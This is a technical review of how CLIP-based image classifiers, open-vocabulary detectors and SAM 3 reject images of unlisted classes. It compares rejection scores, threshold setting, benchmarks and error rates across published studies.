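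| Known classes | Measure | Zero-shot CLIP | ResNet-18 | Linear probe | COOkeD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | Accuracy | 55.8% | 79.5% | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Textures | AUROC, near unknowns | 59.6% | 71.5% | 80.7% | 77.7% |
| Satellite images | Accuracy | 70.1% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Satellite images | AUROC, near unknowns | 72.5% | 94.9% | 96.3% | 94.3% |
| ImageNet-1k | Accuracy | 67.0% | 69.2% | 74.6% | 77.3% |
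| ImageNet-1k | AUROC, near unknowns (NINCO) | 75.1% | 77.7% | 76.9% | 82.2% |

On textures, the small network beat zero-shot CLIP by 12 points at rejecting near unknowns. CLIP was still behind with MCM's temperature of 1, at an AUROC of 61.8%.

The linear probe uses the same image encoder as zero-shot CLIP, yet it classifies 99.6% of the satellite images correctly. The encoder must therefore already separate these classes well, and the weak point is the match between the images and the label text. The prompts may explain some of that weakness. For ImageNet, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used class names that OpenAI had reworded to suit CLIP, and they note that the wording has a noticeable effect. For the other two datasets, they used the original names in "a photo of a {label}", without mentioning satellites or textures.

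The texture test also has overlapping labels. "Polka-dotted" and "striped" are known classes, while "dotted" and "lined" are unknown. A user might reasonably call a lined surface "striped", which would make the image known. Trained classifiers can learn from example images how the dataset separates these labels, but zero-shot CLIP has only the words. Part of its low AUROC is therefore due to ambiguous labels and would remain even if CLIP had seen far more textures.

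Negative labels made the near unknowns harder to reject. With the same CLIP model, NegLabel's AUROC was 55.0% on textures and 65.9% on satellite images, compared with 61.8% and 71.9% for MCM. NegLabel did better on far unknowns, where its AUROC on satellite images was 98.5%, compared with 86.8% for MCM. NegLabel's mining rule drops words close to the known labels, which probably explains some of this.

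COOkeD averages the three classifiers' softmax probabilities for each label, which reveals disagreement that averaging their separate confidence scores would miss. Suppose there are three labels, and each classifier gives 90% to a different one and 5% to each of the others. The classifiers' top probabilities average 90%, but each label's average is only 33%, so the system rejects the image. In the researchers' tests, averaging the separate confidence scores was consistently the worst way to combine the classifiers. For most of their results, they score the averaged probabilities by entropy, which did better on far unknowns.

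The combination is the best choice on ImageNet, but on textures and satellite images the linear probe alone is better at rejecting near unknowns. COOkeD is most useful when a developer can't tell in advance which classifier will fail. It needs a labelled training set, and every image has to pass through two networks.

### The leakage objection

Some researchers think the usual tests overstate CLIP's performance because its pretraining data already covered the supposedly unknown classes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this information leakage in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*. They worry that a method with negative or negated prompts may identify classes CLIP has already learned instead of inferring that something is unknown, and that its good results won't carry over to real use. They also suggest that pretraining could lead CLIP to place an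 unknown image in a known class. They recommend replacing the common object categories in current tests with specialised images, such as pathology slides and satellite data.

The reply is that, by Ming and colleagues' definition, a frog is unknown to a system with the labels {cat, dog}, however many frogs CLIP has seen. Pretraining on frogs gives the model no information about whether the user left "frog" off the list, and the deployed system will know as much about frogs as the tested one. Using that knowledge to reject a frog is therefore as fair as using it to recognise a dog.

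This reply settles which answer is correct and justifies keeping common classes in the tests, since the unlisted objects in most people's photographs are ordinary. But the objection is right that a result on familiar unknowns may not hold for unfamiliar ones. NegLabel showed a similar weakness when its word list lacked names for the unknowns.

Leakage can also mean that the pretraining data contained close copies of the test images. That would be a problem under any definition, because new images won't have copies in the pretraining data. Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pairs most similar to their test sets from a dataset of 200 million and trained CLIP on the rest. Its accuracy fell substantially, although it was still higher on common concepts than on rare ones. They didn't test rejection, so the effect on AUROC could be larger or smaller.

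Switching to specialised datasets, as Li, Zhang and colleagues propose, would not isolate leakage, because the known classes would also be unfamiliar and could also cause a low score. A cleaner test would keep familiar known classes, such as dog breeds, and compare common and rare unlisted animals that resemble those classes equally closely. If the method rejected the common animals much more reliably, the gap would show how much it depends on having seen the unknown classes in pretraining.

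### Treating pretraining images as unknowns

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, come closest to comparing rejection with coverage. They used outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give every label equal probability on images that stand in for unknown classes. For these images they used YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photographs that, according to the paper, were part of CLIP's pretraining data.

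After training CLIP this way, the researchers took more than 20 datasets in turn as the known classes, with the others as unknowns. They found no clear relationship between AUROC and a dataset's similarity to YFCC-15M. This is only weak evidence that coverage doesn't matter. The training pushed CLIP's outputs on its own pretraining images towards "unknown", which the researchers suspect damaged the embeddings. Similarity to YFCC-15M's 15 million photographs is also a crude measure of how well CLIP's 400 million pretraining pairs covered a particular class.

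The same images were poor stand-ins for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary labelled datasets. This table gives the ResNet-50's AUROC on the harder set of unlisted classes for each subject.

| Known classes | No stand-in unknowns | YFCC-15M as unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.1% | 72.6% |
| Bird species | 79.3% | 70.3% |
| Car models | 82.2% | 71.3% |
| Aircraft models | 82.6% | 66.6% |

Outlier exposure worked well in small tests where the stand-ins resembled the test unknowns. A general collection of web photographs contains little that resembles an unlisted aircraft model, and probably includes many listed ones. A developer training with stand-ins should therefore look for images close to the expected unknowns and remove any that show known classes.

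### Choosing a pretrained model

*Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues, 2023) compared 25 pretrained image encoders without using label text. Each test image's score was its cosine similarity to the closest image in the known training set. Among the CLIP models, accuracy on the known classes explained more than 92% of the variation in AUROC on each of four pairs of datasets. A developer choosing between CLIP models can therefore use this accuracy as a first guide, and measuring it requires no unknown images.

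For their frequency results, Udandarao and colleagues compared different concepts within a model, while Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues compared different models on the same classes. Together, the two sets of results therefore don't show that frequent concepts are easier to reject.

They also tested the largest softmax probability over the label texts, as in MCM, with ImageNet-1k as the known classes:

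| Model | Pretraining pairs | NINCO AUROC (near) | NINCO FPR95 (near) | iNaturalist AUROC (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B | 400 million | 72.4% | 83.1% | 89.6% |
| CLIP-L | 400 million | 78.5% | 74.7% | 91.0% |
| CLIP-H | 2 billion | 83.0% | 74.2% | 90.5% |
| CLIP-G | 2 billion | 83.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% |

Larger models were better than smaller ones at rejecting near unknowns, but hardly differed from them on iNaturalist's plants. The two largest also had more pretraining data, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of coverage in the table. CLIP-G still accepts most near unknowns at the usual threshold, and it processes about 78 images a second on one graphics card, compared with 1,382 for CLIP-B. Despite its size, it is also vulnerable to deliberate attacks. Imperceptible changes to the unknown images lowered its AUROC from 94.2% to 49.5% on a test with small photographs.

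Results also depend on the exact set-up. For CLIP-B on iNaturalist, these researchers measured an FPR95 of 52.2%, where Ming and colleagues had reported 30.9%. They attribute the gap to different model weights, though differences in prompts or image processing could also contribute. Published figures therefore can't replace testing the downloaded model in the pipeline that will use it.

Encoders trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger set of labelled images with about 21,000 classes, seem to do even better. With a linear probe, three of them had an AUROC of about 95% to 96% on ImageNet-O, compared with 92.9% for CLIP-G. But ImageNet-O takes its unknown images from ImageNet-21K, so these encoders had probably trained on the unknown classes with their correct labels. They did just as well on NINCO, which might mean the overlap made little difference, or that the 21,000 classes cover much of NINCO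 too. The advantage is real for a user whose unlisted objects are in ImageNet-21K, but the comparison is hard to interpret for anyone else.

### Checking a new domain

A developer can check coverage with a few labelled images before choosing a rejection method. About 20 images per class, taken with the equipment the system will use, are enough to reveal serious problems but too few for fine comparisons. If the model gets 14 of 20 right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 48% to 85%. The images should include ordinary backgrounds and neighbouring objects, given Qu and Xie's results on unusual combinations.

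The check begins with listing several candidate names for each class: the technical term, any common name and a short description. A wildlife project might try "tayra", "Eira barbara" and "a tayra, a dark brown animal like a large weasel". A hospital might compare "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", and a mapping agency might compare "chaparral" with "dry shrubland seen from above". Technical names are less ambiguous but may be rarer in captions. None of the studies above compares scientific with common names, so the developer has to try both. Counting how often each name appears in a public caption dataset can help explain a failure, but a high count may come from another meaning of the word.

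The developer then classifies the images against the full label list and checks each class's accuracy separately, because the average can be high even if a rare class always fails. The developer should also set some images aside to confirm the chosen names, because the best of ten wordings may have scored highest on 20 photographs by chance.

The next step is to classify the same images without any text. A simple way is to hide one image at a time and give it the label of the most similar remaining image. Comparing the two results suggests where the problem lies:

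| With label text | With example images | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | None so far | Test an untrained rejection score |
| Poor | Good | Names or prompts | Reword the labels, then train a linear probe |
| Good | Poor | Too few or untypical examples | Collect more varied images |
| Poor | Poor | The encoder, or the images themselves | Check the labels, then try another pretrained model or train a network |

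The satellite images in COOkeD belong in the second row. In the last row, an encoder trained on the right subject may help, but Islam and colleagues' results on chest X-rays show that it doesn't guarantee good rejection.

The developer should check unlisted classes separately by listing the lookalikes most likely to turn up, collecting a few images of each and temporarily adding their names to the label list. If the model names them correctly, those names should work well as negative labels. If it calls every tayra a dog even when "tayra" is an option, a negative label won't help, and the system will need example images or a trained classifier. Either way, the developer should also compute the chosen rejection score on these images, because a model that can name a class may still fail to reject it when it's unlisted.

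A few labelled images may be more useful for this check than for training. Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues trained a linear probe on CLIP-G with what were apparently ten labelled images per class, and it reached an AUROC of 83.0% to 84.8% on NINCO, depending on the score. CLIP-G reached 83.4% without this training, and a probe trained on all of ImageNet's labelled images reached 90.4%. A small training set may help more on subjects that CLIP handles badly, which leave more room for improvement.

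Developers with many unlabelled images of the known classes can also use pseudo-label probing. CLIP gives each image its best-matching label, and a linear probe trains on those labels as if they were correct. With the energy score, this raised CLIP-G's AUROC on NINCO from 83.4% to 88.7%. It is a poor remedy for classes that pretraining barely covered, because the probe learns CLIP's mistakes. If CLIP labels most tayra images "dog", the probe will learn to do the same.

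## Setting the threshold and testing the system

The threshold for separating known images from likely unknown ones can't be set from a list of labels alone. Even for a zero-shot score such as MCM, Ming and colleagues set the threshold so that about 95% of known images score above it, which requires a sample of known images. For the animal shelter, this means a few hundred pictures of cats and dogs from the camera the system will use. The pictures don't need individual labels, as long as each one shows a cat or a dog.

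### How the label list moves the threshold

At a temperature of 1, an image with a similarity of 0.30 to its own label and 0.20 to every other label has an MCM score of 0.0110 with 100 labels and 0.0011 with 1,000. Ming and colleagues estimated a threshold of about 0.011 for their list of 100 classes. If a developer added 900 labels and kept that threshold, the system would reject everything. Even an image with a similarity of 0.30 to one label and 0.10 to the other 999, about as wide a gap as CLIP usually produces, would score only 0.0012.

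Shortening the list causes the opposite failure, which is harder to notice. A threshold of 0.0011, set for 1,000 labels, accepts every image when the list has only 100, because the largest of 100 shares is always at least 0.01.

Multiplying the score by the number of labels removes most of this effect, since the image gets about 1.10 with either list. But the correction doesn't account for which labels the user added. If the new labels resemble the image's own label and its similarities to the other labels rise from 0.20 to 0.24, the result falls to 1.06. An unknown image with a similarity of 0.27 to one label and 0.20 to the rest would score higher, at 1.07.

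At a temperature of 0.01, the first image's MCM score falls only from 0.996 to 0.957 when the list grows to 1,000 labels, but a single added synonym can halve it. With the raw cosine, a new label can raise an image's best similarity but never lower it, so the system still accepts every image it accepted before and may accept more unknown ones.

### Resetting the threshold with known images

The safest remedy is to keep the embeddings of a set of known images and score them again whenever the class list changes. This is quick because the images don't need to be encoded again. The set needs images of any class the user adds, while images of a deleted class should be removed from it and become useful examples of unknown inputs.

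Conformal inference, a family of statistical methods with guarantees for finite samples, can set the threshold from the scores of n known images. The threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is 5% of (n + 1), rounded down. A new known image from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of rejection. The rule needs at least 19 images, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the lowest score. The 5% is an average over all the sets a developer might have collected, so the true rejection rate for one set can differ, especially if the set is small. With 100 images it will usually be between 2% and 10%, and with 1,000 between 4% and 6%.

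Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, used the same kind of rule to limit wrong acceptances instead. They compared 37 vision-language models, whose raw similarities are on different scales, so each model needed its own threshold. They took 2,000 background images from four public datasets, found each image's highest similarity to any of 553 prompts, and set the threshold at the 1,901st lowest value. A new background image then has at most a 5% chance of matching any prompt. This holds only for images like those 2,000, which were handwritten digits, pets and small photographs of common objects. A longer list of prompts would raise the highest similarities and require a new threshold.

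A related method, conformal prediction, returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. In *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025) applied it to CLIP with a small labelled calibration set. They found that the label sets become less precise because the task's images differ from the pretraining data. The usual guarantee doesn't cover inputs from unknown classes, since none of the candidate labels is right for them.

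One threshold may also treat the known classes unequally. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), which studies tissue images, found that a threshold keeping 99% of all known samples rejected almost no healthy tissue but a significant fraction of the known abnormalities. It therefore uses a separate threshold for each predicted class. The same approach could stop a system from rejecting most pictures of a listed but unfamiliar animal such as the tayra. Setting these thresholds with the 95% rule requires at least 19 images per class, or 19,000 for a list as long as ImageNet's.

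### Resetting it without labelled images

Several recent methods set the threshold from the unlabelled images that arrive in use. Tang and colleagues argue that a fixed threshold is unreliable because scores vary in scale and separation from one setting to another. CoEvo recalculates its dividing line over a sliding window of recent images. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) applies Otsu's method, originally a way to turn grey images into black and white, to each batch. It tries every possible threshold and keeps the one that minimises

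(share below × variance below) + (share above × variance above)

*TTL* (2026) adds the two variances without weighting them by share, so a small, tight cluster of unknown scores has more influence.

These rules work best when known and unknown images are about equally common. Suppose the scores of known images follow a bell curve and those of unknown images cluster tightly three standard deviations below its centre. If half the images are unknown, Otsu's method rejects about 9% of the known images. If only 5% are unknown, it rejects about 35% of the known images, because splitting the large known group reduces the variance more than separating the small unknown one.

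*CLIPTTA* (2025) learns the threshold on the MCM score while adapting the model to batches that mix known and unknown classes. Its loss also pushes the scores of images that appear known further from the scores of those that appear unknown. An early mistake can therefore affect both the threshold and the model.

For a system that seldom meets unknown inputs, a few hundred known images are a better basis for the threshold than any of these methods. An unlabelled stream is more useful for spotting changes. If the share of rejected images suddenly doubles, either new objects are arriving or the known ones have started to look different, and someone should check which.

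### The standard ImageNet test

The usual test does not require choosing a threshold in advance, because FPR95 sets it using the test's own known images, which come from ImageNet. The unknown images come from iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. Most are far from the known classes in subject, since ImageNet's labels mainly name animals and objects rather than wild plants, places or surfaces. Each collection also has its own typical framing and backgrounds. Wang and colleagues, who tested outlier exposure, point out that comparing ImageNet with Places changes both the classes and the image style. A score can therefore do well partly because it is sensitive to style.

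Scores on such tests have become too similar to tell methods apart. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) tested nine CLIP-based methods on a close variant that replaces the scenes with everyday photographs. AUROC ranged only from 90.4% to 94.8%, compared with 60.4% to 82.5% on the near unknowns in SSB-Hard and NINCO.

### Removing the true label

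Miller and colleagues use the same images as both known and unknown examples, by keeping each image's label on the list or removing it. The system therefore can't use differences in style to tell the two groups apart, and the labels of similar classes remain on the list as plausible wrong answers.

They count a known image only if the model labels it correctly with the full list, which CLIP does for 31,023 of the 50,000. With the largest softmax probability as the score, AUROC is 79.7%. At the threshold that keeps 95% of the correct answers, precision is 46.2%, meaning that fewer than half of the accepted answers are correct. The share of unknown images accepted follows from these figures:

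- 95% of 31,023 is about 29,500 correct answers accepted.
- 29,500 divided by 0.462 is about 63,800 answers accepted in total.
- The other 34,300 are open-set errors, or 69% of the 50,000 unknown images.

The table repeats this calculation for all six classifiers, using whichever score gave each the highest precision.

| Classifier | Score | AUROC | Precision at 95% recall | Unknown images accepted |
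|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Softmax | 79.7% | 46.2% | 69% |
| CoCa | Entropy | 80.5% | 46.8% | 69% |
| ALIGN | Softmax | 81.0% | 48.1% | 67% |
| SigLIP | Sigmoid | 81.0% | 52.1% | 66% |
| ImageBind | Entropy | 84.3% | 56.3% | 57% |
| LanguageBind | Entropy | 85.4% | 58.4% | 53% |

A threshold strict enough to give CLIP 95% precision also rejects all but 3.4% of its correct answers, because many unknown images have very high scores.

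Nearer unknowns probably explain much of the gap between CLIP's 69% and the FPR95 of 42.74% that Ming and colleagues reported for MCM on the standard test, but how much is unclear because the tests also differed in other ways. Miller and colleagues used CLIP-B/32, which divides images into coarser patches than Ming and colleagues' CLIP-B/16. Ming and colleagues used a temperature of 1. Miller and colleagues don't give theirs, but it was probably much lower, since entropy did as well as the softmax score in their test and far worse in tests at a temperature of 1. Miller and colleagues also left out the known images that CLIP mislabelled. Such images tend to have low scores, so leaving them out should have made the test easier.

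Precision also depends on the mix of known and unknown images. This test has about 1.6 unknown images for every known one, so precision would be much higher where unknown inputs are rare.

The method is still the easiest for a user-written list, because it needs only labelled pictures of the known classes. When the list is short, though, removing a label noticeably raises the lowest possible score. With ten labels at a temperature of 1, the known image with similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 has an MCM score of 0.109. After one label is removed, no image can score below 1/9, or 0.111, so every unknown image would appear to match better than this known one. Multiplying each score by the number of labels in use corrects this. With only two labels, removing one gives every image a softmax probability of 100%, so the tester has to use the raw cosine or add negative labels.

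### ImageNet-X and its companions

Noda and colleagues built three harder tests. One, **ImageNet-X**, divides ImageNet's classes into 500 known and 500 unknown. They grouped the classes by their immediate parent in WordNet and split each group between the two sides. For example, "dalmatian" is known and "Great Pyrenees" is unknown. Each side has 25,000 images, and both sides draw on the same source. Another test, **ImageNet-FS-X**, adds newly collected, restyled and corrupted images to both sides.

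**Wilds-FS-X** combines images from two practical applications, iWildCam and FMoW. iWildCam has camera-trap photographs with 91 known animal classes. Its unknown images show 90 other kinds of animal or no animal, and some of the cameras are in new places. FMoW has satellite images with 31 known and 31 unknown types of building or land use, and some of the images come from different years. The table gives AUROC for each method.

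| Method | Usual far sets | SSB-Hard and NINCO | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5% | 63.7% | 74.3% | 68.8% | 76.4% | 52.8% |
| GL-MCM | 92.1% | 67.4% | 75.4% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 52.9% |
| NegLabel | 94.8% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 68.5% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| EOE | 93.1% | 67.9% | 77.1% | 71.8% | 62.7% | 55.5% |
| CLIPN | 93.8% | 82.5% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 61.6% | 55.9% |
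| CoOp | 92.4% | 67.5% | 76.6% | 69.4% | 71.4% | 56.4% |
| LoCoOp | 93.5% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 68.4% | 65.5% | 56.0% |
| NegPrompt | 92.7% | 76.9% | 81.0% | 75.1% | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| ID-like prompts | 90.4% | 60.4% | 67.4% | 62.3% | 60.2% | 51.4% |

No method is best on every test set. NegLabel leads on the usual sets, where the unknown classes are very different from the known ones, but does worse than plain MCM on ImageNet-X, where they are closely related. NegLabel's mining rule tends to discard such closely related classes. NegPrompt leads on ImageNet-X but comes last on iWildCam. Changes in image style lower every method's score but barely affect the ranking.

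On the satellite images, every method performs close to chance. CLIP's accuracy on the known classes is only 20% to 23% without training, so much of the problem is that the listed classes are unfamiliar to it. Training improves classification more than rejection. On iWildCam, LoCoOp raised accuracy from 7.6% to 45.4% at the familiar camera locations, but its AUROC over all the images was 65.5%, compared with 72.5% for the same scoring method without training.

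ImageNet-X inherits ImageNet's overlapping labels. If "laptop" is a known class and "notebook" is an unknown one, the test penalizes a system for accepting a notebook computer as a laptop.

### Overlapping and mislabelled test images

Even a perfect system will score poorly if many of the supposedly unknown test images contain known objects. Almost 60% of Places images could take an ImageNet label, so a system that rejected every truly unknown image and accepted 95% of the images with known objects would have an FPR95 of about 57%. That is worse than the 44.7% that Ming and colleagues measured for MCM.

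SUN has the same problem. With an overlap of about 26%, this ideal system would have an FPR95 of about 25%. Tang and colleagues report 5.3% for CoEvo in their test with equal numbers of ImageNet and SUN images, so some of CoEvo's improvement must come from rejecting scenes that contain a listed object. Rejecting them may suit a user who wants one label for the main subject, but it is wrong if an image counts as known whenever it contains a listed object.

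*In or Out?* (2023) introduced NINCO, a test set whose images were all checked by hand for known objects. It concludes that many rejection methods work better than their published results suggest, once images containing known objects are removed from the test data. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives NINCO's size as 5,879 images in 64 classes and describes another manually checked set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images in 637 classes. Either is a better choice than Places for a new test.

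Errors among the known images also affect the threshold. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, examined 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any class. They confirmed that 655 show something outside ImageNet's classes, found an object from those classes in 962, and could not decide on the other 980. The standard test counts all 655 as known. A system that correctly rejects them must therefore accept 96.3% of the genuine known images to reach 95% overall, which lowers its threshold and makes it accept more unknown images.

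The 655 images also make a very hard test, because they come from the same source as the known images and people had already mistaken them for ImageNet classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried eight zero-shot models with seven scores based on the known labels. Even with the best score for each model, FPR95 was between 71.8% and 87.0%, averaging 77.8%. These are the average results with negative labels:

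| Source of negative labels | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| WordNet | 74.6% |
| EOE, 500 generated categories | 70.2% |
| About 20 generated lookalikes for each known class | 58.6% |
| True names of the unknown classes | 13.8% |

When the list of known classes is long, asking a language model for labels one known class at a time evidently helps, whereas generating a few hundred labels for the whole list did little. Using the true names of the unknown classes works far better still, so missing vocabulary seems to be the main obstacle on long lists too. Ordinary unknown inputs should be easier to reject, since Rozumnyi and colleagues drew theirs from images that had fooled annotators.

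### What the error rates mean in use

AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on how common unknown inputs are, but the share of rejections that are correct does. Suppose 1,000 images arrive, 5% of them unknown, and the system has NegLabel's FPR95 of 25.4%. On average, it rejects 47.5 of the 950 known images (5%) and 37.3 of the 50 unknown ones (74.6%), so about 56% of the rejected images are known.

| Share unknown | FPR95 | Unknown rejected | Known rejected | Rejections that are known |
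|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.4% | 149 | 40 | 21% |
| 5% | 25.4% | 37 | 48 | 56% |
| 1% | 25.4% | 7 | 50 | 87% |
| 5%, near unknowns | 69.5% | 15 | 48 | 76% |

In the 5% example with an FPR95 of 25.4%, the system prevents 37 open-set errors but wrongly rejects 48 known images, so it is still worth using if an open-set error does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. When only 1% of images are unknown, an open-set error has to do more than six times as much harm. A developer who can estimate these harms should use them to choose the threshold, because accepting 95% of known images isn't right for every task.

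Mislabelled known images may be a bigger problem than unknown ones. A model with 67% accuracy, such as CLIP-B/16 on ImageNet, would mislabel about 314 of the 950 known images. Even if all 48 wrongly rejected images were among them, the system would still accept about 266 mislabelled known images, compared with 13 unknown ones.

### What to report for a user-written list

A published FPR95 is a poor guide to performance on a new list, so a tester should measure the system at the threshold it will use. The test must use different known images from those used to set the threshold. If the developer tuned any settings on unknown images, the test needs new unknown images too. *ClusterMine* (Adaloglou and colleagues) notes that NegLabel and AdaNeg have settings that are hard to choose without unknown images.

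The report should include:

- the exact labels and prompts, the model version, the score and its temperature, and any negative labels;
- the written rules for synonyms, drawings, toys and pictures with several objects;
- the threshold, and the number and source of the known images behind it;
- the share of known images rejected, for each class as well as overall, and the accuracy of the accepted ones;
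- the share of unknown images accepted, with likely lookalikes separate from far unknowns;
- the expected number of right and wrong rejections per 1,000 images, at a realistic share of unknowns.

Each percentage should be reported with the number of images used to measure it. Rozumnyi and colleagues show that the standard error of a measured acceptance rate is at most 1/(2√n) for n unknown images. With their 655 images, the 95% margin of error is under 4 percentage points. With 100 images, it can reach 10 points, so a test of that size can't distinguish a system that accepts 25% of unknowns from one that accepts 30%.

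Someone should also look at the highest-scoring unknown images and the lowest-scoring known ones, where mistakes in the test set are most likely. For the shelter, the first group might include a fox that the system accepted as a dog, or a picture labeled "frog" that has a cat in the background. Accepting the fox is an open-set error, but the other picture belongs among the known images if the shelter's rules say that any visible cat counts.

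## Rejecting unlisted objects in detection and segmentation

An object detector draws a labelled box around each object it finds. A segmentation model marks each object's exact pixels with a mask. Both work well for pictures like the one of a dog next to a frog, because they can label the dog and handle the frog separately.

An open-vocabulary detector proposes many regions that might contain an object and computes an embedding for each. It compares each embedding with the text embedding of every label on the list, as CLIP does for a whole image, and returns the regions whose best match scores above a threshold. Most proposed regions contain only background or part of an object, so the detector has to reject far more regions than it accepts.

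### Listed objects, unlisted objects and background

A detector given the list {cat, dog} may receive a picture of a dog, a frog and bare floor. It should label the dog and ignore the floor. How it should treat the frog depends on what the user wants to know.

A detector that ignores unlisted objects is useful for searching an album for dogs, where it should draw no box around a frog. But the operator of a conveyor-belt camera needs a box around an unlisted object, such as a glove that fell on the belt, and this detector returns the same empty result for a glove as for a bare belt.

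Most detectors are designed to treat unlisted objects as background. Of the seven that Miller and colleagues tested in 2024, six compare each region with one extra embedding that stands for everything not on the list. ViLD uses an embedding for "background", and the other five use a vector of zeros. Any region's similarity to a vector of zeros is 0, so a region counts as background unless its similarity to some listed class is above 0. A region with similarities of −0.1 to "dog" and −0.2 to "cat" counts as background, but if its similarity to "dog" were 0.05, it would count as a dog.

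CLIP's similarity scores are nearly always above 0, so a detector built on CLIP has to learn to score background regions below the cutoff. It may learn this less well for a frog, which has legs and a dog-like outline, than for a bare floor.

### Open-set errors in seven detectors

Miller and colleagues repeated their classifier test on COCO's validation set, which has 4,952 images and 80 labelled classes. This time they removed the labels of every class in the picture, so any predicted box was an open-set error. The test counts a frog labelled "dog" and a patch of wall labelled "dog" as the same kind of error.

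In this table, mAP is mean average precision, the usual measure of detection accuracy, measured with all 80 labels on the list. Precision is measured at the threshold that keeps 95% of correct boxes, using the score that worked best for each detector. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Detector | mAP | Errors per image, no threshold | Precision at 95% recall | Errors per image at that threshold |
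|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLDet | 40.6 | 23 | 21.9% | 10 |
| OVR-CNN | 34.7 | 38 | 15.3% | 14 |
| RegionCLIP | 44.6 | 100 | 9.9% | 27 |
| ViLD | 46.4 | 300 | 8.4% | 33 |
| Detic | 39.1 | 100 | 8.1% | 32 |
| CORA | 31.6 | 100 | 8.1% | 30 |
| OV-DETR | 43.0 | 300 | 5.9% | 48 |

The raw counts of 20 to 300 errors per image overstate the problem, because four of the detectors returned exactly 100 or 300 boxes for every image, presumably the most their settings allow, and many of those boxes had very low scores. The precision figures are more worrying, since even VLDet leaves about ten wrong boxes and about three correct ones per image at the 95% threshold.

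FPR95 would hide this problem because a detector can lower its false positive rate just by returning extra boxes that are easy to reject. At the FPR95 threshold, VLDet accepts about 44% of its wrong boxes and ViLD only about 11%, but ViLD still leaves three times as many errors per image because it starts with far more wrong boxes.

Detection accuracy predicted rejection performance poorly. ViLD had the highest mAP but the worst overall trade-off between keeping correct boxes and removing errors. But more accurate classifiers tended to be better at rejection. Detectors did better than classifiers when the threshold was strict. At 95% precision, detectors kept 16% to 49% of their correct boxes, while no classifier kept more than 12% of its correct answers.

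Miller and colleagues also added negatives to the detectors, either nonsense words or random vectors with a similar distribution to the label embeddings. The effects varied widely:

| Detector | Added negatives | Correct boxes | Open-set errors | Precision at 95% recall | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OV-DETR | None | 15,818 | 1,485,600 | 5.9% | 43.0 |
| OV-DETR | 100 random words | 13,433 | 239,118 | 27.0% | 40.1 |
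| ViLD | None | 16,011 | 1,485,600 | 7.5% | 46.4 |
| ViLD | 100 random words | 15,772 | 1,088,725 | 2.7% | 47.3 |
| Detic | None | 14,670 | 495,200 | 8.1% | 39.1 |
| Detic | 5 random vectors | 10,070 | 6,346 | 74.5% | 30.6 |
| Detic | 100 random vectors | 371 | 0 | 100% | 0.7 |

(ViLD's precision here uses the softmax score, which did slightly worse than entropy.)

OV-DETR, the only detector without a background embedding, benefited most clearly. ViLD made fewer errors but its precision fell, so the negative words must have removed mainly errors that a threshold would have caught anyway. Detic reached perfect precision by detecting almost nothing. The table calculates recall only from the correct boxes that remain, so Detic's 100% recall leaves out the 14,299 correct boxes it lost. Miller and colleagues looked for a feature of the detectors' design or training that would explain these differences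 and found none, so developers have to test negative words on each detector.

### Asking for something that isn't there

Newer detectors such as Grounding DINO take a text prompt and look for whatever it names. *What "Not" to Detect* (2025) argues that models trained to locate a described object treat the object as present, so they have trouble rejecting descriptions of absent objects.

*LexiDet-OVD* (2026) ran the detector OWL-ViT on 100 images, searching each one only for COCO classes absent from its annotations. At a low threshold of 0.10, 649 of 17,947 queries (3.6%) returned at least one box. At that rate, a search for 80 absent classes would return boxes for about three of them per image, on average. The results also depended on wording. For 176 of 2,799 pairs of an image and an absent class, some names for the class returned a box and others didn't.

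Detectors also differ in how they balance false detections against missed objects. *SpurLens* (2025) used three detectors to search for objects in photographs and found that Grounding DINO often gave false boxes fairly high scores. YOLO-World gave low scores and missed objects, and OWLv2, the successor to OWL-ViT, fell between the two.

How a user enters the class list can matter as much as the choice of detector. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested Grounding DINO on aerial images. The model found 3,409 objects correctly and returned 2,233 false boxes when the classes were in separate prompts, but found only 218 objects and returned 1,748 false boxes when they were all in one prompt. It missed over 95% of the objects either way, so its unfamiliarity with aerial views was much of the problem. OWLv2 found far more objects, 21,408, but also returned 47,058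 false boxes.

### SAM 3 and its presence head

Meta's segmentation model SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) handles absent objects directly. It takes one short noun phrase at a time, such as "striped cat", and returns a mask for every matching object. It considers 200 candidate objects per prompt.

An ordinary detector expects each candidate's score to reflect both what the object is and where it is. Recognising an object often depends on the rest of the scene, while drawing its outline depends on local detail. SAM 3 therefore splits the score in two:

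P(candidate matches the phrase) = P(candidate matches, if the concept is in the image) × P(concept is in the image)

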